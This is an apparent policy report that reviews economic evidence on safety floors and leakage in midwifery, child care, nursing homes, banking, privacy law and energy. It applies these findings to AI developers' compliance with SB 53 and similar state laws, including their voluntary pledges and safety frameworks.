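Legislatures do not assign safety floors at random, so economists rely mostly on natural experiments to study their effects. If deaths fall by 10% in states that adopt a rule and by 3% in other states, economists attribute a fall of about 7% to the rule. This estimate is valid only if deaths would have changed by the same percentage in both groups without the rule.

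### Licensing midwives

Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied the first American laws that required midwives to be licensed. In the early twentieth century, most women gave birth at home with a single doctor or midwife, and in most states anyone could work as a midwife. About 650 mothers died for every 100,000 births. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to require a license, and 18 of them have death records from before and after the change.

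Licensing midwives reduced mothers' deaths by about 7%, or 44 per 100,000 births. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so if licensing affected only their patients and didn't change how many patients they had, it cut deaths among those women by about 18%.

Better hygiene in general could have produced the same fall, so Anderson and colleagues checked whether licensing also appeared to reduce deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth. They found no sign that it did. Deaths attributed to kidney disease or an unknown cause did not rise, as they might have if doctors or midwives had been disguising deaths in childbirth. Deaths in childbirth also had not begun to fall faster in the licensing states before the laws took effect.

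The table shows how the estimated effect varied.

| Group | Estimated change in mothers' deaths |
|---|---|
| States that required only basic instruction | −4.9% |
| States that required an exam | −4.6% |
| States that required graduation from a midwifery school | −12.6% |
| Deaths from childbed fever | −8.1% |
| Deaths from other causes | −6.9% |
| Cities and larger towns | −8.6% |
| Rural areas | −3.5% (could be chance) |
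| States with a larger black population | −8.9% |
| States with a smaller black population | +1.0% (could be chance) |

Even the least demanding licenses seem to have saved lives. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether they had a reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. South Carolina's training mainly taught midwives what not to do and simple rules about cleanliness. These rules addressed a main cause of death, childbed fever, which was an infection that attendants often carried to the mother. Graduation from a midwifery school has the largest estimated effect, but the differences between the three types of license could be due to chance.

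The larger effect in cities fits contemporary accounts that officials enforced the laws more strictly there. However, the estimates from cities' own records are less consistent. Licensing appears to have cut deaths by 19% to 22% in a simple comparison of cities, but by only 6.7% after accounting for each city's own long-term trend, and that estimate is weakly significant.

The size of the later effect is also hard to explain. After 1919, licensing still reduced total maternal deaths by about 6%, although midwives attended only 11% to 13% of births by 1935. If midwives' patients were at average risk, licensing would have had to cut their deaths by about half. The effect is more plausible in the states with larger black populations, which account for the whole estimate, because midwives still attended almost half of births to nonwhite mothers in 1940.

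Doctors, who competed with midwives for patients, led the campaign for these laws. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, even though studies at the time found that women attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. Under Stigler's theory of regulation, such a campaign would be an attempt to handicap a rival, and this one may have been. The laws apparently saved lives anyway, which supports the warning from Salop and colleagues that a rule can serve both its sponsors and the public.

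### Licenses that raised prices

Other studies of licensing have found higher prices without better results. Anderson and colleagues describe research by Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), which found that US Air Force recruits from states with the strictest licensing of dentists had no better dental health than other recruits, although basic dental work cost more in those states. Similarly, a study of nurse practitioners found that where the law barred them from prescribing controlled drugs, routine checkups for children cost more and infant deaths were no lower.

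In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) used transactions on a large online platform to study licensing for home improvement work such as plumbing and painting. Customers paid more attention to a worker's reviews than to whether the platform had verified the worker's license, and there was some evidence that they treated the two as substitutes. In states with stricter licensing, customers had fewer workers to choose from and paid higher prices, but they did not give better ratings. Economic theory would predict this if reviews already reveal quality, because a floor then has less hidden information to make up for.

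But customers can rate only what they notice. A homeowner can see whether an electrician arrived on time and left the kitchen clean, but may not discover dangerous wiring for years. Licensing could therefore prevent fires without raising customer ratings.

Accident records avoid this problem. The best-known study of them, Carroll and Gaston's *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received* (1981), reported that states with more restrictive licensing had fewer electricians for their population, and that places with fewer electricians had more accidental electrocutions. A likely reason is that some people did their own wiring when electricians were scarce or expensive. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on midwives, because the study compared states with one another instead of following them as their laws changed. States with few electricians may also have had more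 farms, older houses or other hazards.

Licensing can also expand a market if the law previously kept the service out. Kiser used American birth records from 1989 to 2021 to study states that began licensing midwives who were not nurses. Home births rose by 20% to 30%, with little sign of change in the health of mothers or infants. Licensing gave these mothers more choice, whereas strict licensing of dentists or electricians usually reduces it.

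### Staffing rules in nursing homes

Some floors require a minimum amount of staff instead of a qualification. Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, studied rules in California and Ohio that set minimum daily nursing hours per resident. They followed individual homes over time and found that the rules increased nursing hours by 5% on average.

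The rules counted an hour from a nurse's aide the same as an hour from a professional nurse, so homes relied more on aides. Suppose a home provides each resident with one hour of care from a nurse at $40 an hour and two hours from aides at $20 an hour, for a total of $80. If the law requires 3.2 hours, the home can comply without spending more by switching to 0.8 hours from nurses and 2.4 from aides, but each resident then gets 20% less of a nurse's time.

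Homes also cut back on staff whom the rules did not count, such as cleaners and cooks. Despite these substitutions, inspectors cited homes for fewer severe violations, and some conditions that need intensive nursing became less common. The floor therefore appears to have improved care, though probably by less than if homes had added the same hours without changing their mix of staff. Only two states changed their rules, so other changes in those states around the same time could have affected the results.

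### Staffing and education rules in child care

American states set minimum standards for child care centers, including how many children each worker may look after and what education staff must have. Studies of these rules are the most direct tests of the theory that a floor can drive firms out of a market.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Firms' Responses to Minimum Standards Regulations*, Chipty and Witte (1997) used data on individual firms from a nationally representative sample of markets and found that minimum standards made firms more likely to leave some markets. When no firm left, standards could raise both the average and the highest quality on offer. This matches Ronnen's model, in which the higher-quality firm also improves its product.

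When standards were too high, however, some high-quality firms left, and both the average and the highest quality could fall. In Ronnen's model, by contrast, the low-quality firm is the one at risk. A child care center can be good in ways the rules do not measure, such as keeping experienced staff for years, and still be unable to afford an extra worker. That could explain why good centers left, but Chipty and Witte measured only observable quality.

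States with strict rules may differ from other states in other ways, such as parents' income. In *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, Hotz and Xiao (2011) tried to remove these differences by using census records from 1987, 1992 and 1997 to follow the same child care centers and local markets as the rules changed. Stricter limits on the number of children per worker reduced the number of centers, mainly in poorer areas. Requiring more education for directors improved quality, mainly in richer areas.

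The measure of quality was whether a center had national accreditation, which centers choose whether to apply for. A director with more education might be better at running a center, or only more likely to apply. Accreditation is also weak evidence about serious accidents, which are too rare to show up in this kind of comparison.

The study's results on education requirements changed between versions. *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standards on Firm Entry* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006), an earlier version, reported that education requirements for staff discouraged accreditation, cut owners' profits and drove some firms out of business. Stricter limits on children per worker looked better in that version because they kept new centers out and seemed to select better ones. Staff and directors do different jobs, which may explain part of the contrast. Even so, the study is not firm evidence that either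 type of rule is better for quality.

The loss of centers is also in doubt. Lee, Sojourner and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Child Care Regulations on Child Care Markets*, repeated the analysis with public data on 2,168 counties from 2011 to 2017. When rules tightened by roughly the equivalent of going from 13 children per worker to 10, the number of centers fell by about 3%, which could easily be due to chance.

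This result is too imprecise to refute the earlier one. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 27% of centers to a gain of about 20%. Only seven states and the District of Columbia changed their limits during those years, and three of the eight relaxed them, so there was little change to learn from.

Lee and colleagues found a significant fall in the number of centers with 20 to 49 employees. Their estimate implies that a tightening of the same size would remove about two thirds of these centers, which is hard to believe. No state made a change that large, so the figure extrapolates beyond the observed data. Some centers may also have shrunk instead of closing, since the number of smaller centers appeared to rise, although that increase could be due to chance. The fall was largest in low-income counties, as Hotz and Xiao would predict, but it was not statistically significant there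 after adjusting for population, income and jobs.

Another test compared areas within 10 miles of state borders. If strict rules make care expensive, centers should gather on the side with looser rules, where they can still serve parents from both states. The stricter side had about 12.5% fewer child care workers for each family with young children, but this difference was not significant, and the number of centers showed no clear jump at the border. In poorer border areas, stricter rules were associated with more child care jobs. Centers may have hired extra staff to comply, so the job figures don't show whether they cared for more children or fewer.

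The Mercatus Center, which generally favors free markets, argues more firmly in *Regulation and the Cost of Child Care* that rules on staffing and group size often raise costs and lower workers' wages without improving care. Lee and colleagues estimated that stricter limits reduce pay per worker by 16%, but this too could be due to chance. They also cite recent evidence that stricter limits do improve quality.

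### Relaxing the rules for medical devices

Most of these studies cover governments introducing or tightening a floor. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied what happened when the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed one. The agency sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest devices generally need clinical evidence and the agency's approval before they can sell them, while makers of the least risky usually need no prior review. The agency sometimes moves a type of device into a lower class, and Rogers compared these devices with similar ones that stayed in their class.

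After the rules were relaxed, inventors produced more and better technologies. Small and inexperienced firms accounted for much of the increase. More firms also entered the market, and procedures that used the devices became cheaper. This is some of the clearest evidence outside AI that a licensing system protects established firms.

Serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not measurably increase, and they fell for some types of device. Rogers suggests that lawsuits explain this. Approval under the strictest class largely protects a manufacturer from claims under state law, so a firm whose device moves to a lower class loses that protection and has more reason to make the device safe. The comparison was therefore between prior approval and liability, rather than between a floor and no control at all.

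These devices are not a random sample, because the agency is more likely to relax the rules for a type of device that has already proved safe, often after years of experience under the stricter ones. The results support relaxing a floor once the risks are well understood, but they are much less informative about whether to impose one on a new technology. Liability is also a weaker substitute for approval when a firm could not pay for the harm.

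### Which floors improved quality

The successful floors on midwives and nursing homes required measures closely tied to preventing harm. Clean hands prevent infection, and nursing hours are much of what a frail resident needs. Stricter credentials for dentists and home improvement workers raised prices without a visible gain. This suggests that legislators should regulate the practices that prevent harm rather than workers' qualifications.

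The studies support that rule only loosely. In the published child care results, education requirements for directors did better than limits on children per worker. In midwifery, the states that required a diploma had the largest estimated fall in deaths. Chen and Grabowski's nursing home results also show how firms can weaken a rule about inputs by buying the cheapest input that satisfies it.

The amount of existing regulation may matter as much as the type of rule. Anderson and colleagues point out that midwives went from no regulation to licensing, while most modern studies look at small changes to occupations that already have many rules. A first safety floor can remove the most dangerous practices, but a later, stricter one may have little left to remove. On this view, the level of regulation in AI is closer to that of midwifery in 1900 than to that of dentistry today.

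The studies also measured different outcomes. Researchers counted deaths among mothers, but judged home improvement by customers' ratings and child care by accreditation. If a floor on plumbers or child care centers prevented a few serious accidents, ratings and accreditation would probably not show it. Part of the apparent difference between practices and credentials could therefore come from how researchers measured quality.

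### Concentration after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, sets minimum standards for how companies handle personal data. It resembles AI safety laws more than a staffing rule does, because much of the compliance work is legal review, documentation and software changes.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose 17%.

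Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the total is 0.30. If the smallest firm loses all its customers and no other firm gains them, the other three have about 44%, 33% and 22% of the remaining market, and the total rises by 19% to 0.358. A rise of 17% can therefore mean that the law hurt small suppliers more than large ones, even if the large ones did not grow.

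Google and Facebook increased their shares of the market. The law gave websites a reason to prefer well-known suppliers, since a website could be penalized for sharing data with one that broke the rules. But by the end of 2018, the number of suppliers per website and overall concentration had both returned to about where they started. Concentration stayed higher among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. This suggests that the threat of enforcement, more than the cost of compliance, drove websites toward large suppliers. It also makes it harder to separate the law's later effects from other changes in the industry.

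In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect on mobile apps. They examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law caused about a third of them to leave. The number of new apps then fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, so the loss of new ones probably mattered more. Using a model of how apps enter the market and attract users, the researchers estimated that the law reduces both app use and consumer benefit by about a third in the long run.

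This estimate depends heavily on timing. The Play Store sells apps around the world, and the law covered any app that handled Europeans' data, so there was no large group of unaffected apps to compare against. Google was also changing its own rules for developers in these years. The long-run figure also depends on the model's assumptions, including how much consumers would have liked apps that nobody built.

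Neither study measured how much people gained from better privacy, so they cannot show whether the law was worthwhile. They do show that a floor can affect competition in ways that a count of closures would miss. The web suppliers mostly recovered their lost business within months, but developers who never released an app would not appear in such a count.

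## Movement of activity to unregulated firms in other industries

Chipty and Witte, like Hotz and Xiao, counted child care centers and measured their quality, but did not follow the children whose parents stopped using them. Currie and Hotz (2004), in *Accidents Will Happen?*, studied injuries and deaths among young American children, whoever was looking after them. Their estimates therefore combine the benefit to children who stayed in regulated care with the harm to those who left. Few studies of any industry do this. Most measure how much business moved to uncovered firms, but not how much risk moved with it.

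### Children priced out of regulated care

A safety floor for child care can attract parents to regulated centers by reassuring them about safety, or drive them away by raising prices. In 1998 the median American woman with a high school education earned $8.61 an hour, 44% more than the median woman without one, so a center required to hire better-educated staff might have to pay much more in wages.

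In a full draft, Currie and Hotz (2001) estimated how child care rules affected children's deaths and families' choice of care. Between 1983 and 1998, the number of states that required head child care workers to have at least a high school education rose from 26 to 50. Other states changed their rules on liability insurance or inspections. Currie and Hotz compared deaths among children under five with deaths among those aged five to nine, whom the rules should affect less. They also used a survey of mothers to see which kinds of care families chose for children aged one to three.

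| Rule | Odds of using a center or preschool | Accidental deaths not involving cars, per 100,000 children under five | Pedestrian deaths in car accidents, per 100,000 children under five |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school education for head workers | −39% | −1.32 | +0.54 |
| Liability insurance | −41% | +0.79 (could be chance) | −0.07 (could be chance) |
| More than one inspection a year | −18% (could be chance) | +1.93 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
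| One fewer child per worker in centers | −6% | −0.32 | −0.04 (could be chance) |

The changes in deaths are relative to the older children. (The draft's text gives death rates ten times as high as its own tables support.)

The education rule made children safer overall, but a rise in pedestrian deaths offset part of the gain. Because small children are unlikely to be hit by a car inside a day care center, Currie and Hotz attribute that rise to children whom the rule had priced out of formal care and who might, for example, have gone along on an adult's errands. On that interpretation, the shift out of formal care canceled 41% of the gain. The net reduction of 0.78 deaths per 100,000 equals 3.6% of all accidental deaths at this age, excluding car passengers. If a fifth of those deaths happen in child care, as Currie and Hotz assume, the rule prevented 18% of the deaths in child care.

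The true leakage could be larger than 41%. A child who left a center might also drown or suffer burns at home, and such deaths would already have reduced the 1.32 in the table. The leakage could also be smaller. In the states that adopted the rule, pedestrian deaths barely changed among children under five but fell among older children, and the estimated rise is relative to that fall. If something unrelated to child care made streets safer for schoolchildren but not for toddlers, the extra pedestrian deaths are not leakage. The net saving of 0.78 is also imprecise enough that it could be due to chance.

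The survey of mothers gives some independent support for the benefit. It covered 6,828 children aged one to five, whom Currie and Hotz followed as the rules changed. The education rule lowered the chance of an injury that needed medical attention by 2.1 percentage points per quarter, from an average of 2.9%. The reduction was concentrated among children under four and those whose mothers worked, as one would expect if better child care caused it. But a 72% reduction is hard to believe. In the part of the survey that recorded child care, children were in care other than their mother's for only about 36% of the quarters, so a rule about child care workers could hardly have prevented most injuries. The margin of error runs from 0.6 to 3.6 points, and the true effect is probably near the bottom of that range.

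It is less clear where the displaced children went. Their use of other care, such as care in someone else's home, rose, but the increase could be due to chance, and the survey did not separate licensed homes from unlicensed ones. Some of the children may have stayed with their mothers.

Where the children went matters because day care was already fairly safe. A study that Currie and Hotz cite found 14.3 injuries needing medical attention per 100 children a year in day care, compared with 35 among children in the wider community. If a rule cut the risk in centers by 18%, and children who left faced the community rate, the gain would disappear once 11% of the children had left. The estimated fall in center use is much larger than that, yet total deaths did not rise. Either the children who left faced much less risk than the community rate, or one of the estimates is wrong. The comparison may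 exaggerate the difference in risk, since the community figure presumably covers all of a child's waking hours and the day care figure only some of them.

The insurance and inspection rules look worse than the education rule because both seem to have pushed children out of centers without clearly making those who stayed safer. The education rule mainly displaced white children and those with more educated mothers, while frequent inspections roughly halved the odds that a black child attended a center. Currie and Hotz concluded that some rules aimed directly at safety may do more harm than good.

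However, the evidence that inspections backfired is weak. Deaths among children under five hardly changed in states that required frequent inspections, and the apparent rise again comes from a fall in deaths among older children. Cancer deaths were also lower when and where these rules applied, although day care inspections cannot prevent cancer. Currie and Hotz suspected that healthier states, perhaps with better hospitals, were more likely to require inspections. California's workplace inspections avoid this problem because they were random, and they reduced injuries. But the firms there competed mainly with others under the same rules.

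The effect of staffing limits is also uncertain. Having fewer children per worker was associated with fewer deaths, but the survey of mothers suggested the opposite, and states changed the limits too rarely to support a firm conclusion.

### Lending outside the capital rules

Regulators set a safety floor for banks by requiring them to fund part of their lending with capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. This makes lending more expensive. Most countries have held all their banks to a similar minimum, but Britain's Financial Services Authority set a separate one for each bank, from 8% to 23% of its assets weighted by risk. British branches of foreign banks followed their home countries' rules, which typically required 8%.

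Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used this arrangement to measure leakage from 1998 to 2007. When the regulator raised a bank's requirement by a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%, the bank cut its lending by about 7%. Foreign branches that lent to the same industries then increased their lending by about 3% for each 1% that the covered banks cut.

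Leakage was only about a third of the lost lending because the branches were much smaller than the covered banks. The 104 covered banks lent an average of £9.5 billion each, or £988 billion in all, so a 1% cut removes about £9.9 billion. The 173 branches lent an average of £630 million each, or £109 billion in all, so a 3% increase adds about £3.3 billion.

Aiyar and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because companies could also borrow from abroad or sell bonds. Their preliminary results suggest the shift was larger within banking groups that owned both a covered subsidiary and an uncovered branch in Britain. Such a group could keep the customer and move the loan from the subsidiary to the branch. Covered banks, by contrast, did not increase their lending when the regulator tightened a competitor's requirement.

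When a third of the lending moves to other lenders, a third of the safety gain is not necessarily lost. If a well-run foreign bank took over a loan, the financial system might be no more fragile than before. But *The rise of shadow banking* (2021) suggests that replacement lenders can be more dangerous. It studied American loans that moved from banks with little capital to lenders outside the banking system. In the 2008 crisis, loans whose new holders relied on unstable funding had larger price swings, and borrowers were less likely to get them renewed.

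A larger shift took place in American home lending, where shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits and face lighter regulation, nearly doubled their share of new mortgages between 2007 and 2015. *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) compared places where new rules and lawsuits burdened local banks to different degrees. Banks cut back most where the burden was greatest, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. In the paper's model, regulation accounts for about 60% of the growth of shadow banks and technology for about 30%. An earlier draft put the split at 55% and 35%, according to Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’*.

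The 60% is a share of the shadow banks' growth, so it does not mean that the rules lost 60% of their effect. A later paper by the same team, *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to measuring that loss. It estimates that if regulators raised banks' capital requirement to 9%, banks would make 88% fewer of the mortgages that they keep on their own books. But they would make more loans to sell to investors, so their total mortgage lending would fall by only 25%, and mortgage lending by all lenders would fall by 10%. These figures imply that shadow banks would replace a fifth of the lending that banks gave up if banks started with half the market, and 43% if banks started with 70%.

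Most of the adjustment in this model comes from covered firms switching to a business that the rule treats more lightly. A regulator may want this, since a bank that has sold a loan can no longer fail because of it. The risk passes to whoever bought or guaranteed the loan.

Shadow banks could take over only some kinds of mortgage. The government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages up to a size limit, so a lender without deposits can sell such a loan quickly. Larger "jumbo" loans are hard to sell, and the lender usually has to keep them. Between 2008 and 2017, shadow banks gained about 30 percentage points of the market for the smaller loans but little of the jumbo market, where banks kept roughly 80% or more. Banks' market share jumps by 30 points exactly at the size limit, even though borrowers just above and just below it should be much alike. This is strong evidence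 that the difficulty of selling large loans kept shadow banks out of the jumbo market.

### Germany's nuclear closures

After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity. Banning part of an industry goes further than setting a minimum standard, but the case shows that leakage can exceed the gain. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly power plant records to predict what each plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. *Out of phase*, emLab's summary of the study, reports that this remained true through 2019, even counting the extra investment in renewable energy that the closures encouraged.

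Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They concluded that the closures could pass a cost-benefit test only if policymakers greatly overestimated the chance or the cost of a nuclear accident. Weighing a steady, measurable harm against a rare disaster requires a reasonable estimate of the disaster's chance and cost, which nobody yet has for AI.

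### Polluters and laxer countries

Economists have long looked for a "pollution haven effect", in which strict environmental rules push polluting production to countries with laxer rules, and have mostly found small effects or none. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews this research and concludes that strict rules can reduce trade and jobs and affect where firms build plants, at least in the short run. The effects were concentrated in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, and were small compared with general trends in production.

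The OECD's *Do environmental policies affect global value chains?* (2016) found a similar pattern in trade between a group of rich countries and large emerging economies in the 1990s and 2000s. Stricter environmental rules had no significant effect on a country's total trade in manufactured goods. They disadvantaged its dirty industries and helped its cleaner ones, but trade agreements and tariff cuts had larger effects.

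These studies do not report leakage as a share of the pollution prevented, and a small effect on trade can come with a larger effect on pollution. Suppose one industry accounts for 5% of a country's manufacturing and half of its pollution. If a tenth of that industry moves abroad, manufacturing falls by 0.5%, which would be hard to detect, but 5% of the country's pollution moves abroad. AI could have the same problem if a few activities account for most of the danger.

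Levinson and Taylor, in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, also doubted that the true effect was zero. Researchers often explain a null result by noting that pollution control is a small part of most firms' costs. That would account for a small effect, but not for stranger findings such as larger effects in cleaner industries or strong exports from industries with high control costs. These findings suggest that some studies failed to separate the effect of the rules from other differences between industries.

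### Conditions for leakage

Compliance costs probably explain much of the difference between these industries. Higher wages are a large expense for day care centers, and use of the centers fell sharply. Few manufacturers moved, and for most of them pollution control is a minor expense. An AI safety floor that delays a valuable model or limits what it can do would therefore cause more activity to move than one that mainly requires documentation and testing.

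Leakage also depends on how good the substitute is. Electricity from coal is as useful to a household as electricity from a reactor, so other sources replaced nearly all the lost output. Shadow banks could replace ordinary mortgages but not jumbo loans. Both cases probably occur in AI. Many models can summarize a document well enough, so customers with simple tasks could easily switch to a developer the rules don't cover, but customers who need the most capable model have few alternatives.

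A weaker model is usually less able to help someone cause a catastrophe, which partly limits the danger of customers moving to uncovered models. A customer who gives up a leading model for a much weaker one may even reduce the risk of catastrophe. The concern is an uncovered model that matches the leading ones in dangerous abilities but has fewer safeguards.

Moving costs less when it only takes paperwork, such as a banking group booking a loan at its foreign branch, than when it requires building a new steel mill. AI is closer to banking in this respect. Developers deliver their models over the internet, and a business can often change supplier by changing its software. Open-weight models spread even more easily because any number of people can download the same model, whereas a foreign branch needed funds for every additional loan and a babysitter can watch only a few children. Users still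 need computers to run the model, but far fewer than its developer needed to train it.

Training a leading model is much harder to move. It requires many scarce chips and experienced researchers, who are also in short supply, so new uncovered developers cannot enter the market as easily as unlicensed babysitters can. Uncovered lenders in the jumbo market similarly lacked a resource the business required. A floor is therefore more likely to cause a quick shift in the use of existing models than in the training of new ones. Over several years, though, the extra customers could help an uncovered developer pay for chips and staff.

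British leakage was large partly because the foreign branches already operated in the same market as the banks they replaced. American AI developers below the revenue threshold can similarly sell to the same customers as the large ones. A large developer has less to gain from moving its offices, because New York's act would still apply to any frontier model it operated in the state. It also could not easily copy the banking groups by shifting work to a small subsidiary, because the state acts count affiliates' revenue.

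Regulators can sometimes close the remaining gap by agreement. Under Basel III, an international accord on bank regulation, countries agreed to reciprocity when a national regulator demands extra capital during a lending boom. A foreign bank's home regulator applies the same demand to the bank's lending in that country, so its branch there loses its advantage. Aiyar and colleagues expected this to eliminate the leakage they had measured, but they could not test it because their data end before the accord. California, New York and Illinois have achieved something similar by adopting much the same text. A comparable agreement between countries could cover foreign companies that sell AI, but it would do little about model weights that people have already downloaded.

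Governments can also influence uncovered firms through something those firms need. Online mortgage lenders rely almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, according to Chicago Booth. In the later model by Buchak and colleagues, raising the cost of financing loans through these companies by one percentage point cuts shadow banks' lending by $600 billion and increases banks' lending by $106 billion. Advanced chips could give governments similar influence over developers that no safety floor covers, if those developers cannot get enough chips elsewhere.

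## How AI developers have complied with safety laws

Developers have clearly produced documents in response to the AI safety laws. It is harder to tell whether they also test more carefully, protect their models better or hold back risky releases, because most of the evidence is what they publish about themselves.

### Pledges before the laws

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily pledged to the White House that they would, among other things, test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights and report their models' limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

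The 16 companies scored an average of 53% on the 30 questions. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, took the top six places. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them earned no points. The three questions in that area covered cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access.

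A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. In most of the pledges, companies did not promise to publish evidence, and a full account of a company's defenses could help a thief. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own. Wang and colleagues had to measure disclosure because the pledges provided no way to check conduct. Repeating the exercise under the new laws would not solve this problem, because a law that makes companies describe their security would raise their scores even if the security stayed the same.

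### What the safety frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, which SB 53 later made compulsory for large frontier developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks published by then against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for sparse information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% only if it was exemplary. Firm promises such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

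The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Anthropic's framework scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on them, and its average of 34% was the highest among the 12 companies. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the 12 companies' provisions for each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
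| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Nine of the 12 companies had no process for discovering previously unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three barely mentioned one. All 12 scored below 25% on specifying how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" without defining them. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control, in which a model escapes its developer's oversight, because the frameworks mostly described research that the companies hoped to do. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. But ten of the 12 frameworks scored at least 50% on explaining who decides whether to release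 a model and on what basis.

These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, and the industries it comes from have had decades to develop their methods. The scores also measure only what a framework describes, not what the company does, so a company with careful staff could score badly because its document was short, and one that ignored its own detailed document could score well. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place with 24%.

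Once a law like SB 53 makes these promises enforceable, a company's obligations depend on how its framework is worded. A company that commits to pause when a model fails a defined test violates its framework if it carries on, while one that says only that it "may consider" a pause can comply with almost any decision. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of a framework.

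### Promises that became weaker

Two companies rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them. In February 2025, xAI committed to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some cases. By August, it said only that it "may" notify them, and it had dropped both the commitment to outside testing of safeguards and the specific danger thresholds in its draft. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

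Google DeepMind's earlier framework set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the pace as an example. The new version dropped the number and allowed the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it would add little risk compared with competitors' models. Neither company clearly explained its changes. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development even if its rivals did not, but it explained the change at length.

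The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that four leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Seven experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence gathered up to early June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The grades are the opinions of a panel chosen by a group that campaigns on AI risk. The evidence that companies weakened their pledges is firmer, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

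SB 53's penalties for broken promises may have encouraged some of this. In December 2025, just before the act took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its older voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues assessed the older policy because they considered it more comprehensive. If the state can enforce only the compliance framework, the fuller promises in the older policy are still voluntary.

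But xAI and Google DeepMind had already weakened their frameworks before the act took effect, and competition is enough to explain why companies dropped their pause pledges. If each company ties its precautions to those of its rivals, a company that weakens its own lowers the standard for the rest, with or without a law. The act did not stop Anthropic from revising its framework, because the company published its reasons.

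### SB 53's first year

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the thinking behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, then having officials verify their claims. The report came out in November 2026, more than ten months after the act took effect, but it still treats basic questions as undecided, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

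The report's contributors know the subject well, and several now have a stake in it. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another works at the California Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group is now at OpenAI.

SB 53 exempts much of what developers file from public records requests. The exemption covers incident reports and large developers' regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, both of which go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so the public cannot yet learn how many incidents developers have reported or whether they have reported all the incidents they should have.

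Officials cannot easily check the filings. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's act has no systematic means of verification, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law firm Akerman finds the same gap in New York's act. Illinois tries to fill that gap with yearly audits. If California's attorney general brings few cases, it could mean that developers are complying or that their violations are going undetected.

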